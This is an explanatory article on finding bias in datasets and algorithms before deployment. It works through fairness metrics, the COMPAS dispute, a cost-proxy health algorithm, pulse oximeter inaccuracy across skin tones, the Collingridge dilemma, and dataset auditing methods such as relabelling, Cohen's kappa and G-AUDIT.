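# Detecting bias in data and algorithms before deployment, and why some harms appear late

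## What bias is, how it is measured, and the stages at which it can be found

Bias in data or in an algorithm is a systematic error or disadvantage that falls more heavily on one group of people than on another. An algorithm here is a procedure, usually a statistical model, that turns information about a person into a score or a decision, such as whether a bank should lend to them. Developers train the model on past records, each of which has a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, such as "repaid" or "did not repay". They later test the model against labels of the same kind.

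Many countries have laws that restrict unequal treatment based on sex, ethnicity, age and similar characteristics, which lawyers call protected attributes. Organisations therefore have legal as well as moral reasons to look for bias before deployment, the point at which a system's outputs start to affect people. They often miss it because some biases in the records go unnoticed and others arise only once people use the system. Medicine has long had a similar problem. Developers study a drug in cells, in animals and in at most a few thousand volunteers, and some harms to particular groups are discovered only after doctors prescribe it widely.

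### Three meanings of the word

People who look for bias do not all mean the same thing by it. Some mean a skewed sample. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients will have few records of people who live far away or cannot afford treatment, so the model may work poorly for them. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali call this representation bias in *ECHO*, a framework for anticipating harms from AI.

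Others mean a measurement that is wrong in a consistent direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this from random error, which may distort any single result but averages out over many. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high is biased in this sense, and repeated weighing doesn't correct it. If the error is larger for some groups than for others, it also causes unfairness. This happens easily with a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

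Criminal records are a proxy for crime. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) studied scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and warned that the data do not measure reoffending directly, because many offenders are never identified. According to FBI figures in the paper, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people labelled "did not reoffend" may therefore have reoffended, and if police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, comparing the groups can mislead.

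Most public argument about bias concerns unequal outcomes, where a system rejects, flags or misdiagnoses people in one group more often than people in another. Even with a good sample and accurate measurements, a model can reproduce existing inequality, which researchers call historical bias. For example, if employers have paid women less than men for decades, accurate payroll records will show the gap, and a model trained on them can repeat it.

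The meanings overlap, and writers try to join them in different ways. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) treats every bias as a break in some symmetry that one could expect, which covers both the statistician's systematic deviation and the ethicist's unfair treatment. NIST keeps the statistical definition but accepts that it does not cover the full range of risks. Different causes of bias can produce the same pattern in the data, which is a practical problem for anyone trying to find bias early. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes this point about historical and measurement bias, both of which produce a variable that correlates with a protected attribute. If women's recorded incomes are lower than men's, employers may have paid women less, or the survey may have missed kinds of income that women earn more often than men do. The data could be identical in both cases, but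 only the survey error would call for better measurement.

### Measuring a difference between groups

An analyst checks a finished model for unequal outcomes by comparing its outputs with the labels and counting the errors in each group. The table below uses invented numbers for a model that screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for an illness and flags some of them to see a doctor.

| | Group A | Group B |
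|---|---|---|
| People who have the illness | 500 | 200 |
| – flagged | 400 | 160 |
| – missed | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not have it | 500 | 800 |
| – wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| – correctly left alone | 400 | 760 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition, here 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Recall is the share of ill people whom the model flags. It flags 400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B, so recall is 0.8 in both. The remaining 0.2 is the miss rate, or false negative rate (FNR). Precision, also known as positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who are ill. The model flags 500 people in group A, of whom 400 are ill, and 200 in group B, of whom 160 are ill, so precision is also 0.8 in both.

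The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags. It is 100 of 500, or 0.20, in group A and 40 of 800, or 0.05, in group B. A healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B, even though the model finds the same share of sick people in both groups and the same share of flagged people are sick in both.

No programming mistake lies behind this. Chouldechova showed that the four quantities are tied together for any model that sorts people into flagged and not flagged. With p as the base rate:

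FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have the condition, and the model correctly flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. At precision PPV, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1−p)N people without the condition gives the false positive rate. With a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 when the base rate is 0.5, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 when the base rate is 0.2.

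So when base rates differ, precision, miss rate and false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups unless the model makes no false alarms. A developer can choose which one to leave unequal, but each choice has a drawback. In the invented example, cutting group A's false positive rate to 0.05 while holding precision at 0.8 would raise its miss rate from 0.2 to 0.8, so the model would miss 400 ill people in that group instead of 100. Matching both error rates at group A's levels would lower precision in group B to 0.5, so half the people flagged in that group would be healthy.

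The best-known real dispute of this kind is over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, answered that high-risk scores had equal precision for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the 6,150 Florida cases that Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed, equal precision made some gap in error rates unavoidable. Closing the false positive gap while keeping precision equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

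The gap can cause harm even though it is arithmetically necessary. Chouldechova also considered a simple sentencing rule under which defendants rated high-risk receive a longer term. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then the extra term multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With rates of 0.20 and 0.05 and an extra term of 12 months, people in the disadvantaged group who do not reoffend would serve 1.8 months more on average than their counterparts in the other group.

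*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. When base rates differ between groups, a single rule that treats equal scores equally will keep producing unequal false positive rates. In criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups. A defender of the measure can reply that it counts the people the system wrongs, and that equal precision across groups is little comfort to someone jailed by mistake.

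One way to choose among fairness measures is by how the system will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, since the main harm is being overlooked, and equal false positive rates for detention. For a score that a doctor reads directly, it prioritizes calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same probability in every group. It also shows that false positive rates can be equalized by giving one group more false alarms without giving the other fewer. In its example, two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a separate, lower threshold for the second group raises that group's false positive rate to 26.9%, matching the first group's unchanged rate.

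Whether auditors find bias therefore depends partly on the measure they use. In the invented table, an auditor who compared recall or precision would find no difference, but one who compared false positive rates would find a fourfold difference. Someone has to choose the measure before the test is run, as officials in Amsterdam did for a model that screened welfare applications.

### Where in a system's life one can look

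The available checks depend on the system's stage of development. Before training, an analyst can examine only the dataset, counting who is in it and asking how the labels were produced. Once a model exists, developers can run it on stored records kept out of training and compute the group measures above. *AI as an intervention* (2025) describes a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases without influencing anyone's decisions. A pilot is a limited deployment in which the outputs do affect people. Once the system is in full use after the pilot, the only remaining method is monitoring, which means measuring the system repeatedly while it is in service.

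Some kinds of bias cannot be found at the early stages because they have not yet arisen. Tantalaki and colleagues sort biases by the step that produces them. Design choices in the model can raise error rates for groups with few records. A test set that does not resemble the intended users can hide an existing disparity. Inspecting the training data would not reveal what they call deployment bias, which appears when an organisation uses a model in a setting it was not designed for, for instance when staff begin to accept automatically a score that was meant only to advise them.

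Medical researchers have spelled out this sequence in most detail, and they took much of it from drug development. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2019) describes the usual path of a medicine. Researchers identify a biological target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and screen thousands of compounds against it. They test the promising ones for toxicity in cells or tissues and then in animals. Trials in people begin only after these tests, and regulators review the results before the drug goes on sale. The process can take 10 to 15 years, and about one in 10,000 of the compounds first tested reaches the market.

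Human trials run in three phases before approval. According to eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, the current text of the US rule, Phase I covers the drug's first use in people. Its purposes include finding the side effects of rising doses and how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and removes the drug (its pharmacokinetics). Phase II tests whether the drug works in patients with the disease and looks for common short-term side effects. Phase III gathers the fuller evidence needed to weigh benefit against risk. The sizes in the table come from *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

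| Stage of an AI system | Whom the outputs affect | Nearest stage for a drug | Typical number of people in the drug stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Nobody | Laboratory search for compounds | None |
| Trained model, tested on stored records | Nobody | Tests in cells and animals | None |
| Silent trial | Nobody, though the cases are live | No close equivalent | – |
| Pilot | People in the pilot | Phases I, II and III | 20–100, then up to several hundred, then 300–3,000 |
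| Full use | Everyone the system handles | Sale, with Phase IV studies | Several thousand per study, plus all other patients |

The comparison is rough, but others have made similar ones. *Clinical deployment environments* (2022) places most machine learning on health records in the preclinical phase because developers evaluate it offline on stored data, much as chemists measure how tightly a molecule binds before it is given to people. Park and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, also use drug and device trials as a model, because statistical scores from computer experiments do not show what happens once software influences care. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) proposes six steps for models that would help choose heart-rhythm drugs: tests on past records, tests on data from other places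 and later dates, a silent trial, early clinical use, a randomized comparison with ordinary prescribing, and surveillance.

A model can be tested on a real patient's data without affecting the patient's care, whereas a drug has to enter somebody's body before anyone learns how that body handles it. But software developers, unlike drug developers, usually do not have to complete the phases of human trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) gives the result of its count in its title. Current rules do not require trials that show patient outcomes across different sites and subgroups. Silent trials have no settled rules either, and their methods still vary from study to study, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of the field.

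### The Collingridge dilemma

Evidence about who is harmed improves at each later stage, but the system also becomes harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this tension in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

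*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but too many other things depended on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects appear late because early technologies are still changing, and their effects show only as people build, deploy and scale them up. The same holds on a smaller scale for a biased model. A poor label is easy to replace before training, but once a hospital has built its staffing and referral routines around the model's scores, the same correction disrupts all of those routines.

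Because Collingridge held that early prediction would fail, he responded to the dilemma by advising people to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling list related advice from his book, such as keeping several technical options open and building systems from many small units instead of a few large ones. An agency that follows this advice might try a new model in one office and keep the old procedure running in the others.

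Croy objected that staying correctable costs money, and that deciding how much to spend requires some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be, which is the foresight Collingridge ruled out. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. An organisation that wants to monitor a model for bias has a similar difficulty, because it has to decide in advance which groups to record. Croy's answer was that some consequences are easier to predict than others. Those of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because people had eighty years of experience with cars. Most models that score patients or defendants today have predecessors, so their developers can study how the earlier ones went wrong.

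## Why flawed data can pass every test

Some of those earlier models had passed their tests. The test records usually come from the same collection as the training records, produced by the same hospitals, police forces or insurers. Tests can therefore show whether the model's patterns hold for new cases, but not whether the records are accurate. If these sources understate illness in one group, the labels in both sets are too low for that group.

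Researchers call this label bias. It is one kind of measurement bias, which can also affect a model's inputs, such as readings from an instrument that is less accurate for some people.

### A perfect score on faulty records

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group need care. Doctors have recorded the need of 180 people in group A but only 120 in group B, perhaps because people in group B see a doctor less often. A model learns to reproduce these records exactly.

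| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who need care | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded as needing care, and flagged by the model | 180 | 120 |
| Recall measured against the records | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 90% | 60% |

Measured against the records, precision is also 100% in both groups and the false positive rate is zero. Chouldechova's formula allows this even though the recorded base rates differ (18% and 12%), because there are no recorded false alarms. An auditor who used every measure in the previous section would find no difference between the groups. In reality, the model misses 20 people in group A and 80 in group B.

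A better model that flagged all 200 people who need care in each group would do worse on this test. Its measured precision would fall to 90% in group A and 60% in group B. Its measured false positive rate would be 2.4% in group A (20 of 820) and 9.1% in group B (80 of 880). A developer comparing the two models would probably reject the accurate one and might conclude that it was biased against group B.

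Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because the same share would still be missing. The developer needs a second source. For example, doctors could examine 100 people from each group whom the records list as healthy, expecting to find about two who need care in group A and nine in group B. But someone has to doubt the records before paying for the examinations. The same problem arises with shortcuts, which are features that predict the label for reasons unrelated to the task, and with skewed laboratory data in drug research.

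*Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) describes how gaps in medical records come about. Poorer patients receive fewer diagnostic tests for some diseases, and they are more likely to get care at several institutions, which may keep their records in different systems. In one example, an emergency department uses a model to decide who gets a bed first, based partly on past diagnoses such as heart failure. If another hospital diagnosed a patient's heart failure, the code may be missing, and the model treats the patient as someone who never had the disease. Statisticians can estimate missing values from similar patients when the record shows a blank, as it does for a blood test that nobody ordered. A missing diagnosis code leaves no blank, so they may not know that there is anything to fill in.

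### Predicting cost in place of illness

US health systems have used commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Outsiders rarely see how these products work, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' health records.

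At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The algorithm used insurance claims from one year to predict a patient's total medical cost in the next. Its developer left race out of the inputs.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from the years 2013 to 2015. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally sick. If H is a measure of health and R is the score, an unbiased algorithm would satisfy

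E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

where E stands for the average. The algorithm failed this check. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can itself miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, but blood tests and blood pressure readings pointed the same way. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

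An auditor who tested the algorithm against its own label, health care costs, would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients later generated $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year on average. All the patients had insurance, so the authors suggest other possible reasons, including transport, demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudice. Because Black patients generated lower costs when equally ill, they had to be sicker to reach the same score.

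To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase probably overstates what a new algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used the patients' actual conditions in the year that the algorithm had to predict.

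The researchers also trained three models of their own, changing only the label. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing, and left race out as before. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
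| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Even a health system whose only goal was savings had a reason to change the label. The programmes exist partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. But they add that the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and increase spending on some other care. The avoidable-cost model fits that purpose better than the total-cost model, and its top group contained about 50% more Black patients.

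Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients and got the same result. In those data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing only the model's label, to one that combined health with cost, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The calculation measured the effect on scores, not how many more Black patients received care. When the study appeared in October 2019, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a better label for a future version. The study is now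 a standard example of a bad proxy, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* lists it alongside COMPAS. Other fields have similar labels. Hiring models, for instance, may learn from supervisors' ratings, which can reflect their prejudices as well as the quality of the work.

### Pulse oximeters

Instruments can also be less accurate for some groups, and their errors can enter a model through its inputs, its labels or both. A pulse oximeter shines light through a body part, usually a fingertip, to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* lists skin pigmentation, poor circulation and nail polish among the things that can affect its accuracy. The device overestimates oxygen saturation more often in people with darker skin.

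The first reports of this problem are nearly 40 years old, according to a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues, summarized in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. It drew wide attention only in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared hospital patients' oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured directly in arterial blood at almost the same time. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, a range that would reassure many doctors, the true saturation was below 88%, which is dangerously low, in 11.7% of cases among Black patients and 3.6% among white patients.

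How much oximeter errors matter for an algorithm depends on whether the readings are used only as inputs or also as the label. Suppose a hospital's model uses oximeter readings, among other inputs, to predict which patients will get worse. If the label is death or a transfer to intensive care, the developer can compare recall between groups and may notice that the model misses more Black patients. But if the label is an oximeter reading below 90%, a patient whose true saturation is 87% but whose reading is 92% is labeled healthy, so the test counts the model's failure to flag this patient as correct.

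Sleep medicine provides an example. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing, or breathe too weakly, during the night, and clinicians grade the condition by counting these events per hour. Some scoring rules count a partial blockage only if the patient's oxygen also falls by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on research at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. In that research, oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer of the events visible in airflow among Black participants than among white ones. If such a rule counts 18 events an hour for a white patient, it might count about 14 for a Black patient who breathes the same way. Doctors commonly treat 15 as the start of moderate disease, so the Black patient would get a milder diagnosis. A model trained on these diagnoses would repeat the error,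 and its predictions would still match its labels.

In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports that 4.1% of the summaries from before the 2013 guidance contained any of these terms, compared with 25% of those since 2016. A company may have run a test that its summary leaves out, so these figures are better evidence about disclosure than about testing.

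After the 2020 study, the FDA issued a safety warning in 2021, funded two hospital studies in 2022 and held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it published draft guidance to replace the 2013 version. According to Undark (2025), the agency recommends that labels state when a device has proved accurate across skin tones, and it proposes to publish a list of such devices. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* notes that the draft does not cover oximeters sold as wellness or sports products, which the FDA does not review before sale.

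The guidance is still a draft, and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only among documents "under construction". In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reported in October that the agency had moved them up to its second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, guidance it intends to publish if resources permit.

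Some manufacturers already advertise accuracy across skin tones. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, gives the new sensor's error as 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This is a root-mean-square error. To calculate it, testers square each difference between the device and the arterial measurement, average the squares and take the square root. A single figure of this kind can hide a gap between groups. Suppose that 17 of 20 volunteers have light skin and an error of 1.5 percentage points, while the other three have dark skin and an error of 3. The combined error is

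√(0.85 × 1.5² + 0.15 × 3²) ≈ 1.8

which is close to the figure for light skin alone. A hospital that wants to know whether a sensor works equally well for all its patients needs a separate figure for each group.

### Trying to imagine the harm in advance

Developers might catch more of these problems if they asked whom a model could hurt before training it. Tantalaki and colleagues designed ECHO as a structured way to do this. It uses an ethical matrix, a table that ethicists first applied to biotechnology in food production. Each row is a person or organisation with a stake in the system, each column is a type of bias, and each cell lists the harms people expect.

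The team tried ECHO on two uses of AI, diagnosing disease and hiring, and chose four stakeholders for each. In diagnosis these were the patient, marginalized groups of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, helped write 40 short scenarios, one for each combination of the two uses, four stakeholders and five types of bias. The participants were 251 students at two European universities, most aged 18 to 25 and studying technical subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a fixed list. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the same questions and pooled its answers with the students'.

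For patients, the most common answer was damage to health and well-being, chosen by 47% to 80% of respondents depending on the type of bias. For job applicants, it was usually a lost opportunity. The researchers then tested whether the type of bias affected which harms people chose, separately for each of the eight combinations of use and stakeholder. The result was clear for one combination, marginalized patient groups in diagnosis (p = 0.001), and four more passed a looser threshold of 10%. If the type of bias had no effect, about one of the eight tests would pass that threshold by chance, so five suggests that people did distinguish between biases. But each scenario had only about 16 answers, and many harms received few votes or none, which makes the p-values unreliable. Some people also chose harms that didn't fit the scenario, such as violence when the scenario contained none.

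The tests found no statistical support for a link between measurement bias and the loss of a service or opportunity, even though Obermeyer and colleagues found this harm where a poor proxy kept sick patients out of a care programme. The method may partly explain this result, since it picks out harms that people choose more often for one bias than for the others. A harm that people expect from every bias will not stand out. Tantalaki and colleagues warn against treating the missing link as evidence that none exists.

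The scenarios state the flaw outright, which is a bigger limitation for anyone hoping to find hidden flaws. One describes a dental AI system that was tested only in city clinics with advanced X-ray machines and misses tooth decay at health centres with older equipment. The students had to imagine the consequences, but they did not have to notice that the testing was too narrow. To write an equivalent scenario for the care-management algorithm, someone would already have to know that it predicts cost and that health systems spend less on Black patients who are equally ill.

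ECHO could still help indirectly, because a team that fills in the column for measurement bias has to think about what its labels stand for. The study did not test this. Researchers could test it by giving several teams real datasets with known flaws, letting only some of the teams use the matrix, and counting the flaws each team finds.

### Who could have found the flaws

Arguably, both flaws were foreseeable, because the relevant facts had already been published. This is largely true of the care-management algorithm. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, and Obermeyer and colleagues cite a 1997 book chapter on the subject. Anyone who knew this and that the algorithm predicted cost could have worked out which group it would disadvantage.

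Measuring the disadvantage required data on scores, race and health for the same patients. Independent researchers usually had no access, because the algorithms were proprietary. The manufacturer could assemble such data, as it did when it repeated the analysis, and hospitals that used the product had scores and medical records for their own patients. But the industry judged these products by how well they predicted cost, as did the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016. Evaluations did not usually check scores against illness, so someone would have had to propose doing so.

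The warning about oximeters was older, and more people could have acted on it. Manufacturers could have tested more volunteers with dark skin and published their results separately. The FDA could have required this in 2013 instead of recommending it. Hospitals already had oximeter readings and arterial measurements from the same patients in their ordinary records, which made the 2020 comparison possible. A developer who builds a model from those records is less likely to notice the problem, because nothing in the column of oxygen readings shows that some are too high. The developer would have to know the research on the device to suspect it.

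Hindsight also makes these flaws look easier to find than they were. Medical records contain many variables, and a developer can't investigate every published disparity that might affect one of them. But checking whether the recorded quantity relates to the real one in the same way for each group would have exposed both flaws, without any guess about the cause. A developer could compare medical costs with laboratory results, and oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements. This check needs a second measurement for at least a sample of people, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, a developer can't check police records against crimes that nobody reported.

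## Auditing a dataset before a model is trained

An audit is a structured check of a dataset or system against stated criteria at one point in time. An auditor who has only data usually starts by checking the documentation for who collected the records, where, when and with what equipment, whom they left out, and how they produced the labels. The auditor then counts the people in the data, checks a sample of the labels, and looks for clues that would let a model predict the label for the wrong reason.

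### Counting who is in the data

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to compare the dataset, feature by feature, with the population the system will serve. This requires a good estimate of that population's makeup.

Such comparisons often reveal gaps. Many skin-cancer image datasets mostly show people with Fitzpatrick skin types I to III, the lighter half of a six-step scale, according to *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*. *State of abdominal CT datasets* rated collections of abdominal scans for several kinds of bias and found selection bias in 57% and racial bias in 52%. Nine collections had a high risk of at least three kinds of bias.

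Separate counts can look balanced when the combinations are not. In this invented dataset of 1,000 scans, half come from women and half from each scanner:

| | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 450 | 50 |
| Men | 50 | 450 |

These scans include only 50 women on scanner 2, so a model trained on them may mistake differences between scanners for differences between the sexes. Similarly, under the pathology recommendations, the mix of scanners should not vary with patients' age, although the mix of diagnoses may. The team can't check every combination of patient characteristics and clinic, so it has to decide which ones matter most. Two sexes, six skin types, ten age bands and five clinics make 600 combinations, so even 25,000 images would give an average of only 42 each.

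An audit should also count missing values by group. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* used five public image datasets. All five record age and sex, but only two record race. The study left out images with incomplete demographic data. This is common, but it can skew a sample if some kinds of patient are more likely to have missing data. One intensive-care dataset has separate ethnicity categories for patients who declined to answer and for those from whom staff could not obtain an answer, some of whom may have been too ill to speak.

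Researchers sometimes merge small groups to get samples large enough to analyze. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper presenting a toolkit for finding bias in medical imaging models, combined Black, Asian, Hispanic and other patients into one "non-White" group in a chest X-ray dataset. The paper acknowledges that this may hide patterns specific to one of the merged groups.

### Checking the labels

The most direct way to check the labels is to relabel a sample. The auditor draws records at random from each group and gives them to experts who see neither the original label nor the patient's group. If the experts change 10 of 200 labels in group A and 30 of 200 in group B, the error rates are 5% and 15%. The auditor should also count missed illnesses and false diagnoses separately, because they have different consequences. Relabelling works well for X-rays, which a second doctor can read, but it can't recover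 a diagnosis that never entered the record.

When people label the data, the auditor can also compare the annotators. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of passages from doctors' notes, in which at least two people independently labelled whether each passage's wording stigmatized the patient. For example, the word "claims" may express doubt about someone's honesty in "the patient claims", but not in "insurance claims".

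Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of passages as stigmatizing and agree on 90% of all passages. Two people marking 10% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

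A kappa of 0 means that annotators agreed no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they agreed perfectly. If kappa is much lower for passages about one group of patients, the labels for that group are less reliable. A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right, because annotators can make the same mistake. For example, a research assistant and several physicians labeled the doctors' notes, and they might all overlook a phrase that patients find insulting.

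Comparing the label with a second measure of the same thing can expose errors that annotators share. The review *From admission to discharge* reports that fewer than 29% of patients clinically identified as having acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have the matching diagnosis code in their records. A model trained on the codes would learn to classify most of these patients as not having the injury. An auditor would calculate the share of patients with the code separately for each group to find out whether the missing codes also cause bias between groups.

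*Label leakage unmasked* examined autism-screening data in which the label was calculated from questionnaire answers using a rule. A model that receives the same answers as inputs can score perfectly by relearning that rule. The label was also a screening result, not a confirmed diagnosis. An auditor can find both problems by reading how the label was produced.

### Shortcuts

Even with accurate labels, a model can learn to rely on a misleading shortcut. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a collection of skin images from two clinics. One mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could therefore learn to associate rulers or a certain camera with cancer.

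The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that had learned to link doctors' ink marks with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives on images that contained the marks. An ordinary test may not reveal such a shortcut, because test images from the same clinics contain the same rulers and marks. The problem appears when someone takes a photo at home with a phone.

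### Utility and detectability

Researchers had found many of these shortcuts by looking through images by hand. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) proposed a systematic search. The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, later extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. The method calculates two numbers for each attribute, which is any recorded property of an example, such as the patient's age or the camera used.

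The first is utility, which measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. With A as the attribute and Y as the label,

utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

MI stands for mutual information, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Suppose two clinics each supply 500 skin images, of which 400 are malignant at the first clinic and 100 at the second. Half of all the images are malignant, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once the clinic is known, the split is 80 to 20 one way or the other, and 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. The utility is therefore 0.28. The researchers also adjust the utility for chance and rescale it so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. They need only the labels and the recorded attributes for this step, and don't train a model.

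The second number, detectability, measures how well the attribute can be recovered from the input X, such as an image. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute and compare its predictions, Â, with the true values. They divide the data into several parts, train on all but one, predict the attribute for the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a network that never trained on it.

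These guesses can be good for a misleading reason. If most cancers come from the first clinic, a network that recognizes cancer can guess the clinic without seeing any trace of the camera. Pavlak and colleagues therefore measured only the information that the guesses add once the diagnosis is known:

detectability = MI(A; Â | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

G-AUDIT corrects its measure of how well networks can detect an attribute in images by training separate networks for each value of the label, for example one on malignant images and one on benign ones, and then comparing their guesses with the truth. To test this correction, the researchers left the images unchanged but assigned a made-up attribute, an "invisible artefact", more often to malignant ones. Networks predicted the attribute well above chance, but its corrected detectability was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

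Holding the label fixed makes sense when the condition affects the input, as cancer affects an image. It can mislead when the inputs help determine the label. For example, injury and disease can both cause death, so among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in the population. The researchers skip this correction for such data. Someone who knows the subject has to judge which case applies, or the team can run the calculation both ways.

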